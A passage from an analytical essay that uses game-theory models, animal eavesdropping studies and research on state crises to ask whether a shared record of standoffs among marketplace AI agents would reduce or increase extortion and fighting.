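Kreps and Wilson mention but do not analyse the case closest to a marketplace, in which a population of extorters and a population of targets meet in random pairs. Their formula still suggests that fights in such a market would end sooner if few agents read the shared log. In a repeated contest between the same two agents, the winner collects its prize from the opponent it has just beaten, but in a market of strangers it collects only from later opponents that have read the log entry. If few of them read it, the prize is smaller, and each side has to give way more often to keep the other fighting. Kreps and Wilson also note that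 doubling the length of the contest makes everything in it take twice as long. A widely read log that follows agents for years could therefore make evenly matched fights much longer.

*Repeated Contests with Commitment Types* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025) finds a similar pattern with any number of contestants. In each round, contestants choose how much effort to spend on a prize worth 1. The highest effort wins, and nobody recovers the effort they spent. Committed types always spend 1, and everyone sees all past efforts, so a contestant that ever spends less than 1 reveals that it is ordinary.

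In their example with three rounds and two contestants, each has a one in eight chance of being committed. In the first round, ordinary contestants spend the full amount three times in seven, and together they spend about 1.14 on average to win a prize of 1. They are also competing to be the only one that still looks committed, since that contestant can expect a profit from then on because its rival holds back. As long as two or more look committed, competition reduces their expected profit to zero.

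A shared log that gives many agents a reputation for resolve may therefore make that reputation less useful to each of them. But Barbieri and Serena's contestants are all fighting over the same prize. Two targets that both refuse extortion aren't rivals in this sense, so one's reputation for refusing doesn't make the other's less useful. Their result applies to agents that use threats to compete with one another, such as two purchasing agents that want the same batteries.

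### Is an agent better off if all its opponents can compare notes?

Many agents will deal with several opponents at the same time. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) consider one incumbent with several challengers, each of which competes only with the incumbent. The contests are linked if every challenger sees what happens in all of them, and informationally isolated if each sees only its own. Fudenberg and Kreps show that the incumbent need not prefer linked contests, even when its reputation dominates play in them. This holds whether it meets the challengers one after another or all together.

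A simple example shows how linking contests can hurt a target. Every week the target deals with the same ten agents, any of which could threaten it. Nine are ordinary and stay away from a target they expect to resist. The tenth is a committed extorter, and the target knows this. When contests are isolated, the target concedes to the tenth agent and loses 2 a week. The other nine never hear about the concession, and they stay away because the target is ready to refuse them.

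Suppose the log links the contests. If the target concedes even once to the tenth agent, the other nine learn that it is ordinary. If all ten then threatened it, it would lose 20 a week, so it does better to resist the tenth and lose 3. The target therefore loses 1 more a week than it would without the log. Total harm rises from 1 to 4, because the target used to settle the demand quietly and the extorter now carries out its threat every week.

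Linking helped in the earlier case of 100 strangers because each came only once, so the target could not build a reputation with any of them without a log. The ten regular opponents can learn from their own dealings with the target, so a log adds little to what they know, but it prevents the target from making an exception.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains that Fudenberg and Kreps argued for measuring the value of reputation by keeping opponents' initial beliefs fixed and changing only whether they can see the agent's other contests. Comparing an agent that might be committed with one that everyone knows is ordinary would mix the effect of the record with the effect of doubt about the agent's type, because that doubt can help or harm the agent even in a single meeting with no record.

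If a marketplace operator turned on a shared log, the agents, their owners and the stakes would stay the same, and only the information would change. The operator should therefore ask whether agents do better with the log than they would against the same opponents without it. Showing that agents with good records do better than agents with bad ones isn't enough, since that could be true even if the log made all of them worse off.

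The result shows only that linking can hurt. How often it does depends on the market, and probably on the number of long-lived opponents. According to a seminar abstract, *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a very patient player facing one opponent can use a little doubt about its type to secure almost its best available payoff, but competition among several long-lived opponents can severely restrict that advantage.

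### When a record harms an honest agent

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine study a different way a reputation can hurt its holder, building on Ely and Välimäki's example of a car mechanic. Half of all cars need a new engine and the rest need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which a car needs. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether they were necessary.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and an honest mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −3 to both. One mechanic in 100 is a bad type that always replaces the engine. An honest mechanic will sometimes get several cars in a row that need new engines. Each replacement doubles the odds customers assign to the mechanic being a bad type, and after seven in a row they stop coming.

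After six engine replacements in a row, an honest mechanic whose next car needs an engine has a strong reason to do a tune-up instead. The wrong repair lowers its payoff by 3, but it proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type and saves its future business. The seventh customer foresees this and stays away. The sixth engine replacement would then drive customers away, so the mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first customer. A very patient mechanic does hardly better than one with no customers, even though honest repairs would have been good for everyone.

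Ely and colleagues identify three conditions that together produce this result. First, customers can choose not to deal with the mechanic, and when they stay away, it cannot repair its record. Second, every action that would make customers want to come also has some chance of looking like the conduct of a bad type. Third, the mechanic must not be too likely to be a type committed to good conduct. Letting customers see how well past repairs worked does not solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

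The result does not apply directly to the extortion game, because a target usually can't opt out of a threat, but it does apply to honest agents whose normal conduct looks like extortion in the log. Suppose a supplier's agent sometimes holds back batteries because a batch is faulty, and the log records this the same way it records cutting off a customer that refused a demand. After several such entries, the agent may ship a faulty batch to avoid another entry. Customers who expect that will buy elsewhere. Recording the reason for holding back each shipment would reduce the risk, but only if the recorded reasons were reliable.

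### Fighting to impress the readers

In Kreps and Wilson's model, agents care about reputation because it affects what their opponent does next. In *Better Feared than Loved* (Long 2015), outside observers decide how two parties split a surplus worth 1 in each of two periods, and they give a larger share to the party they think is tougher. Actual toughness matters only in a fight, where a tough party is more likely to beat a weak one.

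Either party can attack in either period. A fight destroys that period's surplus, and observers see who won but not who started it. Nobody deliberately attacks in the second period, because no later share depends on the result.

In the first version, neither party knows whether it is tough or weak, so both share the observers' beliefs. Observers therefore learn about the parties from the result of a fight but not from peace. Only the party with the worse reputation ever attacks, because it has little to lose and hopes to prove the observers wrong.

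One of Long's sharing rules divides the surplus in proportion to each party's reputation. Suppose a tough party always beats a weak one, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If observers think one party has a 2 percent chance of being tough and the other has a 20 percent chance, the less feared party gets 9 percent of the surplus under peace, which is worth 0.17 over the two periods. An attack has a 41 percent chance of succeeding, and a win would raise its share to 90 percent. Attacking is therefore worth about 0.34, twice as much as peace.

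Parties with equal reputations never fight in this version, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model closely matched reputations produce the longest fights. The results differ because Long's parties each get half the surplus if they leave each other alone, while in Kreps and Wilson's war of attrition one side has to give up the whole prize.

In the second version, each party knows whether it is tough, so observers can infer something about a party that doesn't attack. If they expect tough parties to attack, they will take restraint as a sign of weakness. The more feared party may then attack to protect its reputation.

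Suppose observers think the more feared party has a 50 percent chance of being tough and its rival 30 percent, with everything else as before. If observers expect peace, the more feared party gets 62.5 percent of the surplus in both periods, worth 1.19, which is more than any attack could bring. If they expect it to attack, peace lowers their estimate that it is tough from 50 to 18 percent. Peace is then worth only 0.72, the same as attacking, which would prove that it is tough. In this equilibrium, the party attacks 78 percent of the time if it is tough and never if it is weak, so a fight breaks out in 39 percent of cases.

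With the same reputations and payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. Fighting occurs in one equilibrium but not the other only because observers expect different things. Long shows that an equilibrium with some chance of conflict exists for any initial reputations when parties know their own ability, but he does not show that parties will end up in it.

This applies to AI agents to the extent that readers of the log reward toughness directly. They would if customers chose whichever agent seemed more likely to win a bidding war, or if a marketplace ranked agents by standoffs won. Extorters that choose victims from the log also reward toughness to some extent, since they leave tough targets alone. But a target usually doesn't lose its reputation just because nobody threatens it, since readers have no particular reason to expect it to attack anyone. The face-saving motive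 seems more relevant to extorters, because readers might take a month without threats as a sign that an extorter has lost its nerve.

Recording who started each fight would not necessarily remove the motive to fight. In Long's equilibria, observers can already work out who attacked, because only one party ever has a reason to. He also suggests that hiding the attacker's identity may rule out another motive, where a party that expects an attack strikes too in order to look tougher. His parties can't make binding agreements, and with only two periods they have little opportunity to develop a peaceful arrangement. Agents that can sign enforceable contracts might avoid some of these fights.

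### When does one strong reputation end the contest?

Defenders of shared records could argue that long fights need two closely matched sides, and that a good log would usually show which side is stronger. Kreps and Wilson's model supports this when one side's reputation is sufficiently stronger than the other's. Suppose the log convinces readers that a target has a 64 percent chance of being committed. With the numbers from the running example, the extorter's balance point is 80 percent. An extorter with a 1 percent chance of being committed gives up immediately about 99 times in 100. One with a 20 percent chance still does so three times in four.

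This works only if the extorter is ordinary, because a committed one will fight regardless of what is in the log. The extorter must also lose enough by carrying out its threat. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the balance point against the same target falls from 80 percent to about 11 percent. The extorter with a 20 percent chance of being committed then has the stronger position, and the target, rather than the extorter, sometimes concedes at the start.

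A target also has to build its lead. In the one-sided model, a target had to refuse six times to go from a 1 percent to a 64 percent chance of being committed, and an extorter carried out its threat each time. New agents would start with little or no history, and copies of the same model might start with nearly identical reputations. If their stakes were also similar, neither side would have a clear reason to give way first. Information that readers trust before the first standoff, such as proof that an agent cannot concede, could settle sooner which side gives way.

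Very strong reputations on both sides can also prevent a fight. In Barbieri and Serena's model, two ordinary contestants stop spending the full amount once each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be committed. With three contestants who all look committed, the threshold is about 41 percent. Above these thresholds, the risk that a rival is truly committed outweighs the hope of outlasting it.

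Long's model is the main exception to the defender's reply. In that model, a clear lead in reputation does not guarantee peace, because the more feared party can lose its lead just by not attacking when observers expect it to.

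## Does fighting increase when bystanders can see who won?

In a marketplace with a shared log, every agent would have a record that the others could read. In 2001 the Cambridge biologist Rufus Johnstone modelled such a population by adding eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game. Eavesdroppers play dove against recent winners and hawk against recent losers. Johnstone found that adding them increased aggression. An animal that wins is less likely to face a serious challenge next time, so winning is worth more than the contested resource alone. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that many researchers had expected eavesdropping to make groups less violent, because animals could use what they saw to avoid dangerous rivals.

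In the model, the population is very large and the same two players never meet twice. All players are equally strong, and every encounter has a winner, even without a fight. As in the original game, the population settles where all strategies earn the same.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, where the prize was 1 and losing a fight cost 2, half the population were hawks, a quarter of encounters were fights and the average payoff was 0.25. With eavesdroppers added, the formulas that Baker and colleagues give for Johnstone's game put the population at 50 percent hawks, 40 percent eavesdroppers and 10 percent doves. The share of hawks is unchanged, and eavesdroppers have replaced most of the doves.

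To count the fights, we need to know how often each kind of player won its last encounter. Let *p* be the probability that a hawk did. A hawk beats every dove (10 percent of its opponents) and half the hawks (another 25 percent). It always beats an eavesdropper if it won its last encounter, because the eavesdropper gives way, and wins half the time if it lost. So *p* = 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.4 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2), which gives *p* = 0.6875. The same method gives 0.375 for eavesdroppers and 0.0625 for doves.

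An eavesdropper therefore fights a hawk only when the hawk has just lost, which is 31.25 percent of the time. Two eavesdroppers fight only if both have just lost, and the probability of that is 0.625 × 0.625, or about 39 percent.

| Who meets | Share of encounters | Chance of a fight | Fights as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hawks | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| A hawk and an eavesdropper | 40% | 31.25% | 12.5% |
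| Two eavesdroppers | 16% | 39.06% | 6.25% |
| A dove and anyone | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 43.75% |

Half of all players won their last encounter, so eavesdroppers play hawk half the time. Hawks always play hawk, so including them raises the share of aggressive choices from 50 to 70 percent. Fights make up 43.75 percent of encounters, compared with 49 percent if aggressive players met at random, so the information helps eavesdroppers avoid some fights. But there is so much more aggression that fights are still far more common than the original 25 percent.

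Each encounter gives one of the two players a prize of 1, an average of 0.5 per player. Each fight reduces the loser's payoff by 2, an average of 1 per player. Fights occur in 43.75% of encounters, so the average payoff is 0.5 − 0.4375 = 0.0625, a quarter of what it was without eavesdroppers.

Winning is worth so much more because it affects the hawk's next encounter. Four in ten of its opponents are eavesdroppers. If the hawk has just won, an eavesdropper gives way and the hawk gets 1. If it has just lost, the eavesdropper fights, and the hawk loses 0.5 on average. A hawk that won last time therefore gets 0.6 more on average in its next encounter than one that lost, which is more than half the value of the prize.

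Eavesdropping still increases fighting when the penalty for losing a fight is 4 instead of 2. Fights are rarer both with and without eavesdroppers, but eavesdropping raises them from 6.25 to 16.7 percent of encounters, a larger proportional increase than with a penalty of 2.

Eavesdropping spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off, because it gives an individual a large advantage when few others do it. In the original population of half hawks and half doves, three quarters of recent winners are hawks and three quarters of recent losers are doves. A single eavesdropper can exploit this to get a payoff of 0.375 per encounter, while everyone else gets 0.25. As eavesdropping spreads, recent losers become less safe to attack, because half of them are now eavesdroppers that may attack too. By the time eavesdropping no longer gives an advantage, everyone's payoff is 0.0625. A marketplace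 operator could not expect its agents to avoid this outcome by choosing not to read the log.

### Errors in the record and encounters between relatives

Errors in the log can reduce fighting. Suppose eavesdroppers get an opponent's last result wrong one time in five. With the same prize and cost, the population settles at about 46 percent eavesdroppers, 41 percent hawks and 13 percent doves. Fights fall from 43.75 to 37 percent of encounters, and the average payoff doubles to 0.13. Past wins influence opponents less, so there is less reason to fight for them. Baker and colleagues find that as the record's accuracy falls toward that of a coin toss, aggression and fighting return to their levels without eavesdropping.

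This creates a trade-off for anyone designing a log, because the same errors that remove a reason to start fights also made recorded refusals a weaker deterrent in the models of extortion.

Baker and colleagues focus mainly on relatedness, the extent to which players meet others with the same inherited strategy more often than by chance. At a relatedness of 0, players meet opponents at random from the whole population, and at 1 they meet only players with their own strategy. Higher relatedness makes aggression less successful because hawks meet more hawks.

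Eavesdropping can still increase fighting when the contestants are related. At a relatedness of 0.2, with the same prize and cost, it raises the share of encounters that are fights from 10 percent to about 32 percent. At a relatedness of one third, the population without eavesdropping would consist only of doves and never fight. With eavesdropping, everyone becomes an eavesdropper and 25 percent of encounters are fights. Above about 0.61, doves take over completely even when eavesdropping is possible, so there are no fights with or without it.

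Baker and colleagues found that eavesdropping reduces fighting only under narrow conditions. The harm from fighting must be small relative to the value of the prize, eavesdroppers must make so many errors that they are nearly guessing, and relatedness must be moderate. A log built to be accurate would not meet the second condition.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to relatedness would be a market in which copies of the same policy often meet and operators drop policies that earn little. An aggressive policy would then earn less because its copies would fight each other. But the analogy depends on operators judging a policy by how all its copies perform. A firm that cares only about its own agent has no reason to mind what happens to a rival's copy.

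### When some players are stronger

In Johnstone's game, everyone is equally strong, so bystanders can learn something about an opponent's strategy from its past win, but not about its strength. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) lets strength vary and finds the opposite result.

The animals in the model vary in strength, and the stronger one always wins. Each knows its own strength but not its opponent's, so it fights only if its strength is above some threshold. In the general model, closely matched fights do more harm because it takes longer to find out who is stronger. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose instead that every fight harms each side by as much as the prize is worth, and that two animals that both hold back get half the prize each. Without eavesdropping, the strongest third of the population is then willing to fight.

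Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt then put animals from that top third into groups of three. Two fight while the third watches, and the watcher then fights the loser. Each animal can see one fight that it isn't in. An animal that loses to the loser of an earlier fight should never challenge the winner of that fight, because it cannot win. Even an animal that has won its first fight becomes more cautious about a rival it has seen win. With the costs above, only one in five of these animals would still challenge that rival, or one in 15 of the whole population.

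Here the animals differ in strength, so a bystander that sees a rival win can infer that the rival is probably strong. For most animals, the risk of losing outweighs the benefit of another win. If all the animals were equally strong, a win would not be evidence of strength, and eavesdropping would not make them more cautious.

The result is weaker evidence for shared records than it first appears, because Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt assume that eavesdropping never makes an animal more willing to fight. In their model, the first fight in each group always happens, and weaker animals are not included. The model therefore leaves out animals that start fights to be seen winning, the behavior that produces Johnstone's result. Such animals would gain less in this model, since a weak animal cannot win by luck. In real contests a weak animal sometimes can, and Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt expect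 eavesdropping to discourage aggression less when strength predicts the winner less reliably.

In the laboratory study *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, Przepiorka and colleagues had people repeatedly play a variant of the hawk-dove game and varied what players knew about one another. When players could learn others' reputations for fighting ability, and those reputations were credible, conflict eventually fell and a dominance hierarchy formed. The hierarchy could not form immediately, because it depended on the results of earlier contests.

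*Dominance sharing and assessment in an iterated hawkdove game* finds a similar pattern in a model where the same two animals meet repeatedly. The most successful strategies are to assess the opponent for a limited period and then settle into a stable relationship without fights. The assessment's length depends on how harmful fights are and how much the animals differ in fighting ability. A shared log could shorten that period, or let two agents skip it, if their earlier results against others reliably predicted how they would do against each other.

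### What if both sides defer to the better record?

A record may also reduce fighting in ways that don't depend on differences in strength. McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, also studied strategies based on reputation. According to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, his model tends to produce less fighting at equilibrium with reputation than without it.

Among equally strong players, whether visible records increase fighting depends a lot on whether everyone is willing to give way to an opponent with a better record. In Johnstone's game, hawks never give way, and six in seven fights involve at least one hawk. In a variant without fixed hawks, which is not McElreath's model, a record can make players more willing to fight and still lead to fewer fights.

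Suppose each player sees its own last result and its opponent's. In half of all encounters, one player won last time and the other lost. The recent winner then plays hawk and the recent loser plays dove, so there is no fight. If both won or both lost, they can't use the record to decide who should yield, so each plays hawk with some probability *q*.

The value of *q* depends on *w*, the weight players give their next encounter relative to the present one. Having won last time is worth 1/(2 − *w*) more than having lost, because half of a recent winner's opponents hand over the prize, and the winner then has another win to show. Playing hawk raises a player's chance of winning by one half, whatever its opponent does. In equilibrium, *q* is also 1/(2 − *w*), the value at which this benefit offsets the risk of a fight.

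| Weight on the next encounter | Aggressive choices | Fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, any weight | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 22% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 41% | 0.09 |
| Close to 1 | 75% | 50% | 0 |

If players care only about the present encounter, the record halves the number of fights because it acts as an agreed way to settle disputes, like a coin toss that both sides can see. When players give future encounters a weight of 0.5, they are more aggressive than they would be without a record, but they still fight less. At a weight of about 0.59, they fight as often as they would without one. Above that, the record increases fighting because players with equal records compete hard for the next win.

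In another possible equilibrium, everyone ignores the record, so nobody gains by reading it, and a quarter of encounters are fights no matter how much weight players give to future encounters. But when players use the record, they fight more if they give the future more weight. An agent that makes hundreds of deals a day would give the next one nearly as much weight as the present one. In the extortion game, giving the future more weight helped deterrence instead.

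### Do animals use this information?

Experiments suggest that bystanders treat a rival differently after watching it fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt describe two with fish. Oliveira and colleagues (1998) found that male Siamese fighting fish were most willing to fight rivals they had seen lose to a neighbour, less willing to fight rivals they had never seen, and least willing to fight rivals they had seen win. Earley and Dugatkin (2002) found that green swordtails that had watched a fight were less likely to start, escalate or win a confrontation with the winner.

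The fighting fish treated both winners and losers much as Johnstone's eavesdroppers do. The swordtail result supports the part of the rule about avoiding winners.

Red-winged blackbirds offer a closer parallel to extortion, because the bystanders judge how a defender responds to an intruder. A researcher placed a stuffed bird in males' territories, scored how aggressively each owner attacked it, and recorded later intrusions by neighbours. Neighbours were likely to intrude on males that had not attacked vigorously. The researcher concluded that the birds watch contests to assess their neighbours, although neighbours might also have noticed other signs of weakness in those males.

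It is unclear how widespread this behaviour is. *Social dominance modulates eavesdropping in zebrafish* notes that most research has looked at mate choice and territorial disputes between males. *The role of intrasexual competition on the evolution of male-male courtship display* reviewed 71 species in which males direct courtship displays at other males, and found evidence of eavesdropping in 15. Those 15 included nine of the 20 species where researchers had linked the display to competition between males, but only six of the other 51. Some species may lack evidence only because nobody has tested them.

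These experiments don't show whether eavesdropping increases fighting overall. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite the fish as support for their model, in which animals are more reluctant to fight a rival they have seen win. But the eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model also avoid recent winners, and his model still predicts more fights. To distinguish the two models, researchers would have to compare total fighting in groups whose members can watch one another's fights and groups whose members can't, for long enough that the animals could learn that being seen to win is valuable.

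### What changes when the readers are AI agents?

Johnstone's players follow fixed rules and look only at an opponent's last result. An AI agent could also take its own record into account, which would make it more aggressive. In the worked example, an agent that has just won knows that eavesdroppers will give way to it, so it does best to play hawk against everyone. After a loss, it does best to behave like an ordinary eavesdropper. A single agent following this policy would earn 0.088 per encounter instead of 0.0625. It would play hawk 77 percent of the time, compared with half the time for an eavesdropper.

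This agent would enter some of those fights only to improve its record. When it has just won and meets another recent winner, it would do better in that encounter by playing dove, but it plays hawk because winning is worth about 0.65 more than losing in the encounters that follow.

Reading longer histories has the opposite effect, at least at first. Over many encounters, hawks win 69 percent of the time, eavesdroppers 38 percent and doves 6 percent, so about 30 entries would usually be enough to tell them apart. An agent that knew its opponent's type could give way to hawks, take the prize from doves, and challenge eavesdroppers only after winning its own last encounter. It would never fight and would earn 0.17 per encounter.

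That advantage would not last if many agents did the same. If every eavesdropper recognized hawks and gave way to them, a hawk's average payoff would rise from 0.0625 to 0.25, so more operators would want to deploy hawks. An agent that reads a long history gives way to a hawk because it believes the hawk will never yield, which is the same reason an extorter avoids a committed target.

The effect of a log also depends on which outcomes are recorded as wins. In Berger and De Silva's model, a reputation for toughness helps defenders keep what they have, but it doesn't help them take anything from others. In Johnstone's model, a hawk that forces a dove to back down is considered a winner, which makes its next opponent more likely to back down too. If a marketplace log recorded successful extortion as a win, extorters would likewise have an incentive to build a record against agents that always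 yield, then use it against agents that might otherwise have resisted.

Whether strength differences would calm such a market depends on what decides its standoffs. If two purchasing agents start a bidding war and the one with more money always wins, smaller firms can learn from its past wins to back down, which saves both sides money. This is close to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's case. But if the winner is whichever agent was set up to hold out longer, the log records stubbornness rather than strength. An operator can make its agent more stubborn by rewriting an instruction, whereas an animal can't quickly become stronger after losing a fight. If many operators do this, past results become a poor guide to who will give way, and agents that rely on the log get into fights it was meant to help them avoid.

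## What happened when states and people knew each other's record?

States already have something like a shared record of standoffs. When a government gives in to a threat, diplomats and newspapers usually report it, so any other government can find out. People in laboratory experiments can also have a record, and the experimenter decides what it shows. This evidence is about humans, but it can test whether readers of a record behave as the models assume.

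### Do challengers pick states that have backed down?

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used a standard list of 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, which includes threats to use force, shows of force and border violations as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they looked at whether one had started a dispute with the other. In their main measure, a country that yielded in a dispute without using force received a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year. The score then fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero.

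A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Some of that gap arises because certain countries get into many disputes, so they both yield and are challenged more often. After accounting for this, and for military capability, distance, alliances and type of government, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found that the risk more than doubled.

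Their result on bystanders is the most relevant to a shared record. When they excluded the opponent that had won the concession and looked only at countries that had no part in the dispute, the increase was about 60 percent. Outsiders therefore seem to act on how a standoff ended, but less strongly than the opponent does.

States also seem to care what the past standoff was about. A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over something else had a far smaller, statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader made no detectable difference, so the reputation apparently belonged to the country rather than to the leader who had backed down.

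Standing firm discouraged later challenges less than yielding encouraged them. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before, but this effect is close to zero without controlling for how many disputes a country gets into.

A record of aggression can also backfire. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that earlier studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors often found that both bullying and conciliation in past crises hurt states later.

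Whether a doubled risk makes yielding a mistake depends on how often a country would be challenged anyway. Suppose it normally faces one challenge every ten years, and yielding doubles the risk at first, with the effect fading over a decade as in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's measure. Yielding then leads to about 0.55 extra challenges on average. In the running example, yielding means a loss of 2 and resisting a loss of 3, so resisting is better if it prevents more than half a later challenge. The two choices are therefore almost equal. A country that faces a challenge every two years would have good reason to resist. But war can do far more damage than a concession. If resisting meant a loss of 10, it would have to prevent four later challenges to make up the difference.

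### Do leaders look at the record at all?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo were replying to sceptics such as the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who argued in 1996 that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to circumstances rather than to the opponent's character. If so, leaders have no reason to expect another retreat when circumstances change. Mercer thought leaders do attribute unwelcome firmness to character, so in his account a state can gain a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

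Daryl Press went further in 2005. He studied what German leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War expected their opponents to do, and found no evidence that they based these predictions on whether the opponent had backed down before. In his account, they looked at the balance of power and what the opponent had at stake. Ted Hopf had earlier reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions. If Press and Hopf are right, readers would mostly ignore a log of standoffs.

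Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer that leaders learn what an opponent cares about partly from its past conduct. A leader may conclude from a rival's several retreats that it cares little about distant colonies, and from then on mention only that conclusion. A historian who searches for references to the retreats will miss their influence.

Research on crises alone will understate the effect of reputation. A potential challenger uses the record when deciding whether to start a crisis. Once the crisis has begun, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and what the other side says in negotiations. And if a reputation for resolve deters every challenger, there is no crisis to study.

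Their example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Beforehand, Argentina's foreign minister reasoned that Britain had always made a deal over its colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, and would not respond with force. After the invasion, Argentine officials still said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they no longer cited the earlier cases. Someone who studied only the weeks of the crisis would find no direct sign that Britain's record had mattered.

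The Falklands case supports the reply on timing, although most historians think the Argentine junta also had domestic reasons to invade. It gives less reason to hope that a record will prevent fights, because Argentina expected a concession based on Britain's record and its invasion led to war.

The reply explains how Press could have missed an effect, but it does not prove that there was one. That depends on the statistics.

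### Fighting to protect a reputation

Leaders often say they are fighting for their country's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70 percent of the justification for remaining in Vietnam. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because leaders who want a war for other reasons can also use reputation to justify it. A better test would compare leaders whose concern for reputation differs for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

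*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) makes such a comparison between American presidents raised in the South and those raised elsewhere. The Southerners, about a third of the total, grew up in what psychologists call a culture of honour, where a man has to defend his reputation for resolve, with violence if necessary, even against minor slights. Such honour tends to matter most where property is easy to take, authority is weak and people know one another's reputations. A marketplace with a shared log and no enforcement would have all three features.

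Under Southern presidents, international disputes were twice as likely to involve force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

An earlier version of the study, in *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012), covers 192 disputes, each between the United States and one other country. Of these, 64 occurred under 11 Southern presidents and 128 under 23 others. Both groups entered disputes at the same rate, about 1.6 a year. To see whether chance could explain the differences, Dafoe and Caughey repeatedly reassigned the label "Southern" to presidents at random. About 3 percent of these shuffles produced a pattern as strong as the real one. They then ran 96 versions of the test, most of which paired each Southern president with a similar non-Southern one. The median figure across these versions was about 7 percent.

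That is fairly good evidence for a sample of 34 presidents, and it fits the escalation camp's prediction about conduct. Leaders who cared more about looking resolute got into no fewer disputes, and their disputes were more violent. They also won more often, which explains why an individual leader might want a reputation for resolve even if it makes disputes worse overall.

However, the finding may not extend to targets of extortion. Dafoe mentions a working paper limited to disputes in which the United States was the target, where an insult to honour should matter most. It found no difference in how far Southern and non-Southern presidents escalated.

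Dafoe also compared leaders around the world with themselves at different times. New leaders should care more about having a good reputation, because they have had less chance to establish one and have longer to benefit from it. He found that new leaders behaved as his theory predicted for people who care more about reputation. New agents in a marketplace, with empty logs, would have the same incentive.

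The effect of honour norms on violence may depend on how many others share them. *Honor in the Wild*, a study of violence in school classes, suggests that a pupil who holds strong honour norms is more likely to be violent. But in a class where many pupils signal that they would retaliate, violence may do a pupil more harm than good, which would weaken the effect. Similarly, in Barbieri and Serena's model, ordinary contestants hold back once they think their rivals are very likely to be committed.

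Governments that face several separatist movements have a particularly clear reason to fight for reputation, because if they give one region independence, others may ask for it. The political scientist Barbara Walter has studied governments that fight one group to discourage the rest. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) summarises her 2009 finding that governments could deter later separatists by building a reputation for toughness.

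A visible concession can also lead the side that made it to start a fight. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report a study by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic, who found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. In 1975, soon after its defeat in Vietnam, the United States responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the container ship *Mayaguez*, partly to show that it was still resolute. The extortion game leaves out this possibility because its target can only yield or resist. An AI agent whose log shows that it backed down might likewise look for an easy opponent to threaten.

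### When will a target believe that one concession is enough?

Powerful states often fail to get what they demand, even when their threats are believable. The political scientist Todd Sechser argued in 2010 that weak targets resist to deter further demands. In 2016 he found that targets were more likely to resist when they had more reason to expect future demands, for instance because the challenger was close by, had attacked them before or could project force over long distances.

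In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) accept the pattern but explain it more simply. A threat gives the target a choice only if complying brings safety. If the target expects further threats whatever it does, it gains nothing by conceding and may as well keep what it has. This holds even if the target doesn't care what others think of its resolve.

In the running example, a target that yields loses 2, and it loses another 3 if the extorter carries out the threat anyway. A greater than one-in-three chance of this, in the target's view, is enough to make resisting the better choice.

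Cebul and colleagues tested their explanation in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as advisers in an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The survey randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China, after settling an earlier dispute with Vietnam, had kept to the agreement for five years or pressed Vietnam for more.

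When China had shown restraint, respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand. They had more faith in its assurances and found its threat just as credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable but the assurances less so. In this scenario the effect on the threat was larger, so respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues expect that extra power could make people more willing to resist when the threat is already fully believable.

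The respondents were ordinary citizens reading about a hypothetical crisis, and China was the only challenger. But the survey assigned China's record at random, so China's strength or other qualities cannot explain the difference. In the data on real disputes, a state's strength or other qualities could explain it.

A log that shows whether extorters come back for more would therefore help restrained extorters collect. Their targets would yield more often and fewer threats would end in harm, but extortion would also become more profitable, which could encourage more of it. Cebul and colleagues treat successful coercion as the goal, whereas a marketplace operator would welcome the reduced harm but not the stronger incentive to extort.

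The same log also weakens every assurance, because an extorter can promise only for itself. Even if it never returns, other agents can read that the target yielded and make their own demands. Cebul and colleagues suggest that assurances matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, since a concession is then better evidence of what the target will do next. This fits the much larger effect that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found for repeated disputes over territory.

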